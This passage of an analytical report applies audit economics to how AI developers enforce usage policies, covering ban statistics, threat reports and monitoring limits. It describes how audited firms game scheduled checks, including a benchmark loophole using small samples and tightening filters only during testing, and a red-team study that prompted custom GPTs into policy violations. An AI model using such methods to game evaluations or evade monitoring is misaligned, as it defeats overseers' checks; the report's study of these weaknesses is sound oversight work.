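| Violate openly | 0 | 0.5 | 200 | 500 |
| Hide lightly | 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 110 |
| Hide heavily | 40 | 0.05 | 60 | 90 |

Without warning of an inspection, the firm has no time to hide anything. When the penalty L is 400, violating costs 200, so it complies. With warning, it can hide lightly for a total of 50, so it does that instead. If the brand then raises L to 1,000, light hiding costs 110, which is more than complying. But heavy hiding costs only 90, so the firm hides more instead of complying.

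The brand has made the penalty two and a half times as large, but the expected penalty has risen only from 40 to 50 because the chance of detection has halved. The brand's auditors will find fewer violations after the crackdown, and the brand could easily mistake this for progress. *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (Langlais, 2006) finds a similar paradox in a model of crime, in which tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests but more crimes.

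A penalty above 1,200 would make the firm comply even with warning. But a brand can take away only the business it gives a factory, and a developer that closes an account can take away only what the account is worth. At the original penalty of 400, either surprise visits or more thorough ones would make the firm comply. For example, if visits were thorough enough that light hiding cut the chance of detection only to 0.3 and heavy hiding only to 0.2, violating would cost the firm at least 120.

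Becker argued that a regulator could save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, objected that large fines also encourage offenders to spend money on avoiding detection, which is a waste for society. Dechenaux and Samuel (2016), in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, found that the best fine in their model is always the largest possible one when inspections are a surprise, but may be smaller when the regulator announces them.

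### When a crackdown makes conditions worse

The firm in the example either complies or doesn't, but factories also choose how careful to be, and a crackdown can make them less careful. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, modelled a supplier that can spend money on complying, deceiving its buyer's auditor, or both. The published version sets out a "backfiring condition" under which more auditing leads the supplier to hide more and take less care. The condition is sure to hold when the supplier is likely to hide its problems successfully. Care helps a supplier pass an audit only if its deception fails, so a manager who expects a forged payroll to fool the auditor has little reason to pay the correct wages.

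Publishing bad audit reports, lending money to suppliers, and penalizing them for harming workers or trying to deceive the auditor can all backfire in the same way. Paying a supplier less, however, can make it more careful, because it has less to gain by lying to keep the order.

That last result calls for caution. Suppliers under price pressure were more likely to subcontract without authorisation. The Bangladesh Accord made brands help pay for repairs, which were hard to fake, so the backfiring condition probably didn't apply there. Plambeck and Taylor have only anecdotal evidence that the condition is common. Newswise reports that Taylor's own remedies include making deception more expensive and giving employees hotlines to report hazards.

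Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, worked out more exactly when enforcement backfires. A polluting firm in this model tries to minimise

cost of care + cost of hiding + (v × p × d × L)

where v is the chance that it breaks the rule at all. Care lowers v and hiding lowers d. More frequent visits raise p, which makes care more valuable, but they make hiding more valuable too. If the firm responds with so much hiding that p × d × L ends up lower than before, it takes less care. This happens when each extra dollar of hiding cuts the remaining chance of detection by a larger percentage than the dollar before. Larger fines have exactly the same effect as more frequent visits, because p and L enter the formula in the same way.

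In Heyes's model, more thorough inspections always increase care because they make hiding less effective. This result depends on an assumption about how inspection works that may not hold for some kinds of deception. For example, a longer interview does little good if the worker is still afraid. Even so, the result gives a brand or a developer a reason to prefer fewer, more thorough inspections where hiding is easy.

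Heyes also found that a crackdown can seem to work at first and then become less effective, because a plant can take more care immediately but needs time to become harder to inspect. AI customers may adapt much faster, since rewriting a request takes less time than rebuilding a plant. A developer that measured misuse only in the first weeks after introducing a new filter could overestimate how well it works.

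### What the checker gains by checking

So far we have assumed a fixed chance of a visit, but inspectors respond to incentives too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses a known result, the "paradox of penalties", in which a larger penalty lowers the rate of inspection and leaves the rate of violation unchanged when the inspector and the firm respond to each other.

In the earlier example, C = 100, d = 0.5 and L = 400, so the firm is indifferent between complying and violating when the chance of a visit is 50 per cent. If L rises to 1,000, a 20 per cent chance is enough, so the inspector can make fewer visits. The violation rate does not fall, because it settles at the level where the inspector's expected gain from a visit just covers its cost. Violations fall only if visits become cheaper or the inspector is rewarded more for catching them. The paradox is weaker if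 the inspector can commit to a visiting rate in advance, and economists dispute how well it holds when the parties interact repeatedly.

Outside auditors have another choice, since they can visit and then write a soft report. Telling the truth pays an auditor when

chance of exposure × penalty for a false report > chance of losing the client × value of the client

If an honest report carries a 20 per cent risk of losing a client worth US$50,000, the auditor's expected loss is US$10,000. If a false report has a 2 per cent chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the auditor US$300,000, the expected penalty is only US$6,000, so the auditor gains by softening the report. Raising the chance of exposure to 5 per cent would reverse that, because the expected penalty would rise to US$15,000. In Gujarat, back-checks raised the expected penalty for a false report, and random assignment of auditors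 lowered the expected loss from an honest one.

An auditor that lies for one client risks its reputation and therefore its other clients, which should keep a firm with many clients honest. In *Rating the raters* (2009), Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet tested this argument with a model of credit rating agencies, which usually earn their fees from the companies they rate. In the model, concern for reputation kept an agency honest only if enough of its income came from sources other than rating complex products. This suggests that reputation would be a weak check on an auditor that earns most of its income from two or three AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that an auditor could more easily avoid depending on one client if it also served other kinds of companies. But experts in the most capable AI models are scarce, and many own shares in AI companies.

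A government can also choose the wrong way to pay private regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares bounties for catching unsafe AI companies with payments that every regulator receives but can lose if the government later discovers wrongdoing the regulator missed. Bounties attract regulators while unsafe conduct is common, but a regulator that deters such conduct loses its income. Revocable payments reward deterrence, but the government then needs its own way to discover what regulators missed.

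For a developer policing its customers, the corresponding condition is that enforcement pays when

expected harm to the developer from tolerating misuse > profit from the customer

The nearest existing model is in *Social Responsibility Auditing in Supply Chain Networks* (Zhang, Aydin and Parker, 2019), which considers a buyer that loses money if someone exposes a violation at one of its suppliers. If an audit finds the violation first, the buyer has to pay to fix the supplier or bear the cost of dropping it. An AI developer that drops a customer loses income instead. The developer's decision also accounts only for harm that reaches it through lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity, so a scam victim's losses don't count unless the developer's staff care about them.

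### Enforcement falls hardest on small accounts

A developer that expects tolerating a certain violation to cost it US$10,000 has a financial incentive to cut off a subscriber who brings in US$100 of profit a year, but not a business that brings in US$2 million. If developers act on these incentives, they will give large customers warnings and extra time for violations that would get small customers suspended.

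A fair test of this prediction would compare customers of different sizes who committed similar violations, with similar evidence against them. The prediction fails if the large customers lose access as often and as quickly as the small ones. A count of banned accounts can't test it, because a developer may have far more small customers than large ones.

The prediction might fail for purely commercial reasons. A large customer's product may reach millions of people, so the harm may grow along with the profit. The developer also has cheaper options than ending the contract, such as asking a business to suspend one end user and keeping the rest of the revenue. The prediction could also fail if a developer's leaders are committed enough to its mission to lose money preventing misuse. The best evidence of that would be a developer cutting off a profitable customer before any scandal or lawsuit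 forced it to.

### Misuse moves to where the developer cannot see

Plambeck and Taylor warn that even when a buyer makes a supplier's own factory compliant, the supplier can pass part of the order to an unauthorised workshop. Governments have had similar trouble. Chilean auditors checked public purchases made by auction more than twice as heavily as comparable direct contracts. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz found that audits led officials to use auctions less, which reduced competition among suppliers. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found that when Ecuador's tax authority could check part of a firm's return against other parties' records, firms made offsetting changes in parts that were harder to verify.

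A customer who wants to misuse AI can switch to a downloaded model, a reseller or a developer that monitors less. Zero data retention also makes misuse harder to detect, though a business may want it for unrelated reasons.

Researchers could refute this prediction by showing that when a developer tightens its monitoring, total misuse falls by about as much as misuse on that developer's service. They would need a measure that doesn't depend on any one developer's logs, such as fraud reports from victims, because a developer's own figures will fall whether misusers gave up or moved to another service.

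How much misuse moves elsewhere depends on how good the alternatives are. If a downloaded model is noticeably worse at the task, or a reseller charges much more, some people will stop. So monitoring can be worthwhile even if some misuse moves. The prediction that misuse will move depends much less than the others on the developer's motives, because even a developer that sincerely wants to stop misuse can't see a model running on someone else's computer.

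### Auditors chosen by the developer soften their findings

When a developer chooses its own auditor, the auditor can lose its next contract by reporting honestly. It can avoid this without lying by accepting a narrow scope, describing a serious failure as an opportunity for improvement, or leaving a finding out of the summary.

To test the prediction that auditors write milder reports when the developer chooses them, a regulator could assign one auditor at random, let the developer choose another, and give both the same access. If their reports were equally severe across many such pairs, the prediction would fail. A single critical report from a developer's chosen auditor would not refute it, because the prediction is about average severity.

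A developer may also want a demanding auditor to tell it privately about dangerous flaws but prefer that customers read a milder report, much as Intertek wrote two different reports on V.K. Garment. If so, auditors would soften their findings most in the reports outsiders see, and researchers who compare only confidential reports might miss this.

Reputation could keep auditors honest if they have enough other clients and false reports are often exposed. Professional norms could keep them honest even without exposure, because some auditors would rather lose a client than sign a false report. These norms are more likely to hold if auditors who refuse to soften a report can find other work.

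### Known test dates flatter the results

In the worked example, warning alone turned a firm that complied into one that violated. Makofske found a similar effect in real restaurant inspections.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated how a company could game audits under AI regulation. The company reports a performance figure in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor checks four of them. If the company knows which four, it can report honestly in those rounds and overstate its performance by five percentage points in the rest without ever being caught. When the auditor kept the choice of rounds private, the simulated company was caught in all 30 runs, whether it overstated its performance in every round or guessed which rounds to report honestly.

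The result for audits with known dates follows from how Burnat and Davidson set up the simulation, so it doesn't show how often real companies cheat. The simulation is more useful for finding loopholes. In another version, the company bases its report on 100 people instead of 1,000, which raises the auditor's allowance for chance error from about three percentage points to almost ten. A five-point exaggeration then passes every time, even in a surprise audit. A minimum sample size closes this loophole but would also flag an honest company that had only a small group to report on.

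The prediction fails if surprise tests and scheduled tests of the same AI system give the same results. It should hold best for things a developer can change quickly. A developer could tighten a filter for a week of testing and relax it afterwards, but changing a model's capabilities at short notice would be harder. A developer would also gain less from knowing the test date in advance if it recorded every change to its live system and let auditors read the record.

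### Findings without consequences change little

If L is zero, the expected penalty is zero no matter how often the auditor visits or how much they find. A firm that cares only about money will then ignore the report. Failing grades at Gap's suppliers, for example, led to no improvement until Gap tied the grades to its purchasing.

Besides a fine, L could be the loss of customers, investors or staff over a published report, which would give a developer a reason to act even without a regulator. But the developer may then concentrate on what the public can see. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on an economic theory by Bénabou and Tirole, who divide the motives for responsible behaviour into sincere concern, material gain and reputation. If outsiders judge a company only by its visible actions, those actions can crowd out work that outsiders can't observe. For example, a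 developer might publish a new safety policy promptly without fixing the underlying problem.

The simplest test of the prediction would be to compare how developers respond to similar findings when a penalty or contract is at stake and when neither is. If they fix the problems equally often and equally fast in both cases, consequences matter less than the prediction implies. Researchers would have to verify that the repairs were made, because a developer facing a penalty has more reason to announce a repair it hasn't made.

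A finding can also change behaviour simply by giving a company new information. Auditors told some Vietnamese managers, for example, that they had misunderstood the overtime rules. An AI developer may also be unaware of a flaw in its model and may want to fix it for its own reasons. The prediction therefore applies mainly to problems that the developer already knows about and could fix only by giving up revenue or delaying a release.

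## How developers police the customers they can see

When a developer runs a model itself, enforcement starts with software that scans requests and responses. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early version. Classifiers (programs trained to recognise a type of content) and simpler rule-based filters picked out material that might break the usage policy. Human reviewers checked that the classifiers were blocking the right things. OpenAI could warn, temporarily suspend or, in severe cases, ban users who kept sending such material. It also investigated unusual traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse.

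Anthropic can warn customers, slow down or limit their access, suspend them or close their accounts on suspicion of a violation alone. Filters in its products also block some outputs immediately, but under its policy a block is not in itself evidence that the customer broke a rule.

That caution is justified. Suppose one request in 10,000 breaks the policy, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 0.1 per cent of compliant requests. Out of 10 million requests, it would flag 950 violations and about 10,000 compliant requests, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

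Reviewing the whole account helps because false alarms are scattered across many customers, while a scammer's requests accumulate in one account. For businesses whose software calls Claude directly, Anthropic bases warnings on thresholds of violations across the entire account, but its help page doesn't give the thresholds. Large customers would reach a fixed number of violations sooner, since an app with a million users will produce some misuse however careful its owner is, but a fixed percentage would let one misuser among the million go unnoticed.

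A customer banned by Anthropic can log in to the closed account and fill in an appeal form. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, and its members can request a review. Factories are treated more gently in one respect, because they usually have at least a month to fix a breach while orders continue, whereas a banned customer loses access before appealing. Anthropic warns on its help page that replies are slower than normal.

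### Checking who the customer is

Anthropic forbids banned customers from returning through another account, but someone who ignored the rest of the policy will probably ignore that rule too.

Identity checks make a ban harder to escape. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, explains how developers could adapt the checks that banks use against financial crime. A developer could ask for an identity document or a photograph, ask what the customer wants the model for, and build a risk profile that makes suspicious activity easier to spot. These checks cost money and link a name to conversations that may be very private. They are easier to justify for dangerous capabilities that few people need than for ordinary chat.

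Developers can also use such checks to loosen restrictions. A security researcher looking for flaws in a client's software may send much the same requests as a criminal. Anthropic lets these researchers apply to its Cyber Verification Program, and a similar programme covers the life sciences. Customers who qualify get filters adjusted for their work.

Verifying a customer resembles a brand approving a factory, and it has a similar weakness, because an applicant may be honest when they apply and misuse the model later. But the developer can keep monitoring a verified customer's requests, while a brand learns little between audits.

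### What continuous observation adds

AI customers have no audit day to prepare for, as factory managers do, and some reveal far more than a factory would. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments for fake social media profiles. One group also asked ChatGPT to edit its internal work reports, which discussed how to build believable personas and keep platforms from detecting them.

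The requests revealed less about who these people were. OpenAI could not establish exactly which institution the second group worked for. It also had to check the social media site X to learn that most of the posts had attracted little or no attention.

A developer can also have evidence of misuse on its own servers without noticing it. OpenAI shut down a scam operation in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT for romance, investment and impersonation schemes, but the investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). A request for a friendly message may look harmless to the developer even if another company can easily see the rest of the scheme. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that one Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. In such cases,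 each developer may see only part of the operation.

### Rules that requests cannot verify

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Some of its rules concern things that happen far from the model. If Claude controls machinery that could injure someone, and does so without a person approving each action, a qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service, and something other than the model must enforce limits on things like speed and force.

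Anthropic can't confirm any of this by reading requests. It would have to send someone to look at the machine, as brands send auditors to factories, but its usage policy doesn't provide for inspections. Anthropic may therefore know less about a customer's emergency stop than a brand knows about a supplier's fire exits.

The policy also changed what counts as a violation. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic banned networks of fake websites meant to influence search engines and AI answers. The company also dropped a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and took journalism off its list of high-risk uses. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, notes that the new version adds warnings and limits to its list of sanctions.

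An earlier revision, described in Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), had taken effect in September 2025. Each revision can change the number of violators even if nobody behaves differently. A campaign consultant who used Claude to target individual voters, for example, might have been breaking the rules in October 2026 but complying with them a month later.

### Eleven million bans

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. The figures below come from its updates of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last column divides successful appeals by all appeals in the same period. It is approximate because the company may decide some appeals in a later period.

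| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Misuse may have grown, but Anthropic may also have gained customers, improved its detection or repeatedly banned the same people as they opened new accounts. The updates don't give the total number of accounts, so we can't calculate what share of customers lost access.

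The updates also don't break down the bans by reason. The reasons listed on Anthropic's help page include repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service, and opening an account from a country where the company doesn't offer Claude. A student in an unsupported country who only wanted help with an essay could count the same as someone who tried to design a weapon.

The two updates from 2025 mention only violations of the usage policy, while the two from 2026 also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. If Anthropic began counting more kinds of ban when the wording changed, the earlier and later figures are not comparable. But the new wording was already in the January 2026 update, so the change doesn't easily explain the jump in the following six months.

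The number of child safety reports a developer makes can depend on its detection methods. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. Most came from matching uploaded files against known abuse material, but 2,018 came from a classifier built to detect material nobody has catalogued yet. Without that classifier, Anthropic would have made fewer reports from the same uploads.

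The number of wrongful bans is just as hard to estimate. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, but only about 3.5 per cent of bans led to an appeal. If the people who didn't appeal were as likely to deserve reinstatement as those who did, the company wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That estimate is probably far too high, because a scammer with hundreds of accounts has little reason to appeal. But 42,000 may be too low, since some innocent people give up and reviewers can reject a good appeal.

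Appeals were also about three times as likely to succeed as in the previous six months. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more forgiving. A second team could find out which by reviewing a random sample of bans without knowing the first decision. This would work much like Gujarat's back-checks and would include people who never appealed.

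### The cases developers choose to publish

OpenAI's threat reports consist mainly of case studies. Its June 2026 report covers the two Chinese groups but gives no total for banned accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. That figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's millions of banned accounts, because one network can control many accounts and most banned accounts never appear in a case study.

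Anthropic publishes individual cases as well as totals. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse.

Other developers and the police can learn from these reports what to look for. As evidence about enforcement, the reports have the same weakness as the factory case reports, since nobody chose the cases at random. But they are biased in the opposite direction, because Human Rights Watch looked for audits that had failed, while a developer chooses its own cases and usually reports how it stopped the activity. Readers also can't check a developer's account against its records, although outsiders could do this at V.K. Garment.

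The EU's Digital Services Act also requires Anthropic to publish reports on content moderation, enforcement and complaints for certain features of Claude.ai.

### An outside test of OpenAI's store

Outsiders can test enforcement without a developer's records by looking for violations themselves. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues did this with custom GPTs in *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025). Custom GPTs are chatbots that people build on OpenAI's models by adding instructions, files or links to other software. OpenAI reviews them, partly by machine and partly by hand, before listing them in its public GPT Store.

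The researchers searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework", which correspond to OpenAI's rules on romantic companionship, privacy and academic dishonesty. They found 821 GPTs and managed to test 782. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-4o model wrote five direct requests that fitted the chatbot's description and might lead it to break the relevant rule. GPT-4o then judged the answers against a more detailed version of that rule. A GPT failed if any of its five answers broke the rule.

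Of the GPTs, 459 (58.7 per cent) failed this test. The failure rate was 98 per cent for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4 per cent for cybersecurity ones.

The automated judge seems to have been reliable on direct requests, where its judgments matched a human annotator's on 39 of 40 answers. The researchers had also tried indirect requests, such as role-play, but left them out of the main test because human annotators agreed on those answers little more often than they would have by chance.

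The researchers searched for the kinds of chatbot most likely to break these three rules, so the 58.7 per cent can't be applied to the whole store. It measures whether a GPT can produce a forbidden answer, not how often it does so in ordinary use. Rodriguez and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound, since longer conversations or more deceptive prompts might expose more violations. But the rate could also be too high. OpenAI's rule on academic dishonesty was a single sentence, so the researchers had to decide what it covered, and OpenAI might have judged some of the essays acceptable.

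The researchers sent 688 of the sets of requests to ordinary ChatGPT to find out whether the builders were responsible for the failures. In this group, 382 GPTs had failed, and their base model, GPT-4, failed on the same requests in 348 of those cases (91 per cent). It passed in the other 34, and also failed in 14 cases where the GPT had passed. Results for GPT-4o were almost identical.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that most violations came from the base model, which is convincing for academic work. One popular GPT, advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay when asked, and nothing in its description suggests that its builder intended this. The conclusion is weaker for romance, because OpenAI's rule banned GPTs "dedicated to" companionship. Publishing an artificial girlfriend broke that rule even if ordinary ChatGPT would also act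 as one. Some romantic GPTs also had personas, or links to outside companion services, that did not appear in the base models' answers.

A brand that sets an impossible delivery date shares responsibility for the overtime its code forbids. In the same way, a developer shares responsibility for violations if its model readily does what its policy prohibits, and banning the customer doesn't change how the model behaves.

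The researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later the company thanked them and, although it already had their list, pointed them to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time, which was impractical for so many. After another two weeks, seven of the reported GPTs had disappeared from the store, though OpenAI may have needed longer to investigate.

Cost shouldn't stop developers from testing more. The evaluation cost US$10.06 in model fees, or just over one cent per GPT, while an ordinary factory audit costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. The models in the study are old, so the failure rates may not apply to current ones, but a developer could repeat the test every week.

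### Holding back a model

In November 2026 Anthropic took a much more expensive step. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause will last until the classifiers improve and has delayed some launches.

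Anthropic can monitor requests continuously, yet it judged its filters too weak for its next models, so a developer may not detect everything that passes through its servers. The equivalent for a brand would be to delay a new clothing line until its audits were good enough to catch forced labour.

The pause is also evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue to prevent misuse. Amodei writes that Anthropic has done so at many points. But outsiders can't yet tell how weak the classifiers were or what standard they must reach, so when the pause ends they will have to trust the company that the classifiers are good enough.

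### Do small accounts lose access first?

Delaying an AI model for everyone is different from cutting off one valuable customer. The economic models predicted that developers would treat small accounts more harshly than large ones for similar violations. Anthropic's ban totals don't show whether this happens, because they don't separate free accounts from paying ones, or US$20 subscribers from multinationals.

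Customers whose use broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's filing with the American financial regulator for a planned sale of shares. The company warned investors that tighter restrictions on such customers could slow its growth.

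So paying customers also break the rules, and strict enforcement slows growth. But the figure could represent many small subscribers or a few very large businesses. It's also unclear from the warning to investors whether Anthropic kept serving these customers, because growth would suffer whether the company had already cut them off or was still planning to.

A little evidence goes against the prediction. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on the programmers' site dev.to, mentions reports of whole companies losing access to Claude, and Anthropic's help page has a procedure for organisations on hold. Business customers can evidently lose access too, though this doesn't show whether they are treated more patiently than individuals. In the GPT Store, popular chatbots were no more likely to fail than obscure ones, but popularity is a poor measure of revenue, and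 most of the failures came from a base model that all the builders shared.

Developers clearly have an incentive to spare large customers, but none of this evidence shows whether Anthropic or OpenAI acts on it, so I leave the prediction open.

A developer could test the prediction with its own enforcement records. For each confirmed violation, it would need the severity, the strength of the evidence, the customer's spending, the volume of requests, and the dates of detection and every sanction. Volume matters because a business with a million users will produce more violations than one person even if it is more careful. An outside auditor could also give two groups of reviewers the same case files, with the customer's name and spending removed from one set. If reviewers suspended the anonymous customers but only warned the named ones, that would suggest that knowing the customer's name and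 spending made them more lenient.

The developer could help test the prediction by publishing how much it earned from customers after first confirming that they had broken its rules. The prediction would look right if large customers accounted for most of that money and small customers had been quickly banned for similar violations.

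## Customers a developer cannot see or cannot easily refuse

A developer can enforce its usage policy only if it can see what a customer does and is willing to lose that customer. Some ways of supplying an AI model hide the requests or who sent them, and some customers bring in a lot of money or have power over the developer. These cases help test the economic models' predictions that misuse moves to where developers can't see it and that developers treat valuable customers leniently.

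### Where visibility ends

Under zero data retention, the developer still runs the model, so it can scan and block requests as they arrive. But it keeps no conversations for reviewers to read later. If a fraud only becomes obvious after a month, the developer can't go back to see how it began, and nobody can recheck a disputed decision against the original text.

Many businesses buy access to a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If the cloud company runs the model, the developer may see only what the cloud company passes on. Klyman notes that contracts with these partners often restrict how customers may use the model, but that it is unclear how far the contracts change the developer's own policy. The developer can negotiate the terms and ask for reports of misuse, but it then has to trust a partner that earns money from the same customers, much as brands have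 trusted suppliers to check their own subcontractors.

A developer sees even less on a classified government network. The details are rarely public, but a lawsuit revealed some about Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security agencies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores, and it cannot change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The court called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit".

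Requests from a reseller's customers reach the developer's servers under the reseller's account. The developer can scan the text and suspend the reseller, but it can't tell whether a thousand requests came from one person or a thousand people unless the reseller honestly reports this.

A customer who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numerical values it runs on, sends the developer nothing at all.

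| How the customer gets the model | What the developer can still check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with zero data retention | Who the customer is, and each request as it arrives | That past requests were as harmless as they looked to the scanner |
| Through another company's cloud | The contract, and whatever the cloud company reports | That the cloud company looks for misuse and reports it |
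| On a classified network | How the model behaves before delivery | Almost everything the customer does with it |
| Through a reseller | The text of the requests | Who sent them and why |
| By download | Public products and papers that name the model | Nearly all use, and any changes to the model |

Customers often choose these arrangements for good reasons. A hospital may want zero data retention to protect its patients, and an army can't send secret documents to a company's ordinary servers. So a large amount of use that the developer can't see is not in itself evidence that misuse has moved to these arrangements.

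### Licences without inspectors

Of the 30 developers that Klyman compared in 2024, 12 openly released their flagship models. The Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, licensed its Falcon 180B model with a short list of banned uses, including harming minors and spreading disinformation. Stability AI, which makes image models, listed more than 45. The longer list was no easier to enforce. Klyman reported that nobody had tested in law whether developers could enforce the use restrictions in one common family of licences, and that few people would be paid to do so.

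Some terms are easier to check from outside. The Falcon licence also banned users from offering the model to others as an online service, and Alibaba restricted companies with over 100 million users from using one of its models. A developer can spot a public service or a company of that size. But these rules mainly protect the developer's business, and the developer can't check the rules that protect the public, such as a ban on harassment.

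Klyman argues that a licence can discourage misuse even if nobody enforces it, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors. That is plausible for a company with a legal department and a reputation. Similarly, some Vietnamese factory managers began paying the correct overtime rate once an auditor told them what it was. A scammer, however, already knows that fraud is forbidden. If the scammer can use the model without an account, the developer has no account to close, and its only remaining threat is a lawsuit against someone it probably can't identify.

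### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In early 2025, several news organisations reported that the Israeli military had relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the matter with help from an outside firm, interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents. In May it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defence had broken its terms of service. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

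In August 2025, a joint investigation by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, largely in the Netherlands. The reporters had leaked Microsoft documents and sources in both the company and Israeli intelligence. Some of the intelligence sources said the recordings had helped the military prepare air strikes.

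Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft cut off some storage and AI services to a unit within the ministry, but kept the ministry as a customer. Smith said the reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, and had not looked at any of the customer's content. He also thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

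An audit could have found some of this earlier. Microsoft must have known how much storage it was billing for, and an auditor would have had good reason to press for an answer about what a surveillance agency was storing there. The first review's published conclusion concerned harm to people in Gaza, which is very difficult to establish from a supplier's records. Mass surveillance would have been easier to investigate. Similarly, nobody had asked Rana Plaza's auditors to test whether the building was structurally sound.

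No audit confined to Microsoft's records could have shown that the files contained phone calls. Somebody had to open the files or talk to a person who knew what was in them. The journalists found such people, but Microsoft's reviewers evidently did not find enough of them the first time. For a customer like this one, a safe way for employees to report concerns may be more useful than another inspection.

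The case gives some support to both predictions. Microsoft restricted a large customer only after newspapers had exposed what the customer was doing, and even then only in part. That fits a company that acts when the harm reaches its own reputation, though Microsoft may simply have lacked the evidence before. The misuse may also have moved to another provider. The Guardian reported that the unit took its data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article, and that sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, Microsoft's decision ended its own involvement but not the surveillance. However, the case was mainly about storage, and an AI model may be harder for a customer to replace.

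### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, began with the terms of a two-year contract worth up to US$200 million, which the Department had awarded in July 2025. The usage policy for this work was already looser than the public one, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

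In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

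Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he warned, the Department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second implied that it was essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to the military. The formal letter arrived on 4 March, and the Department gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

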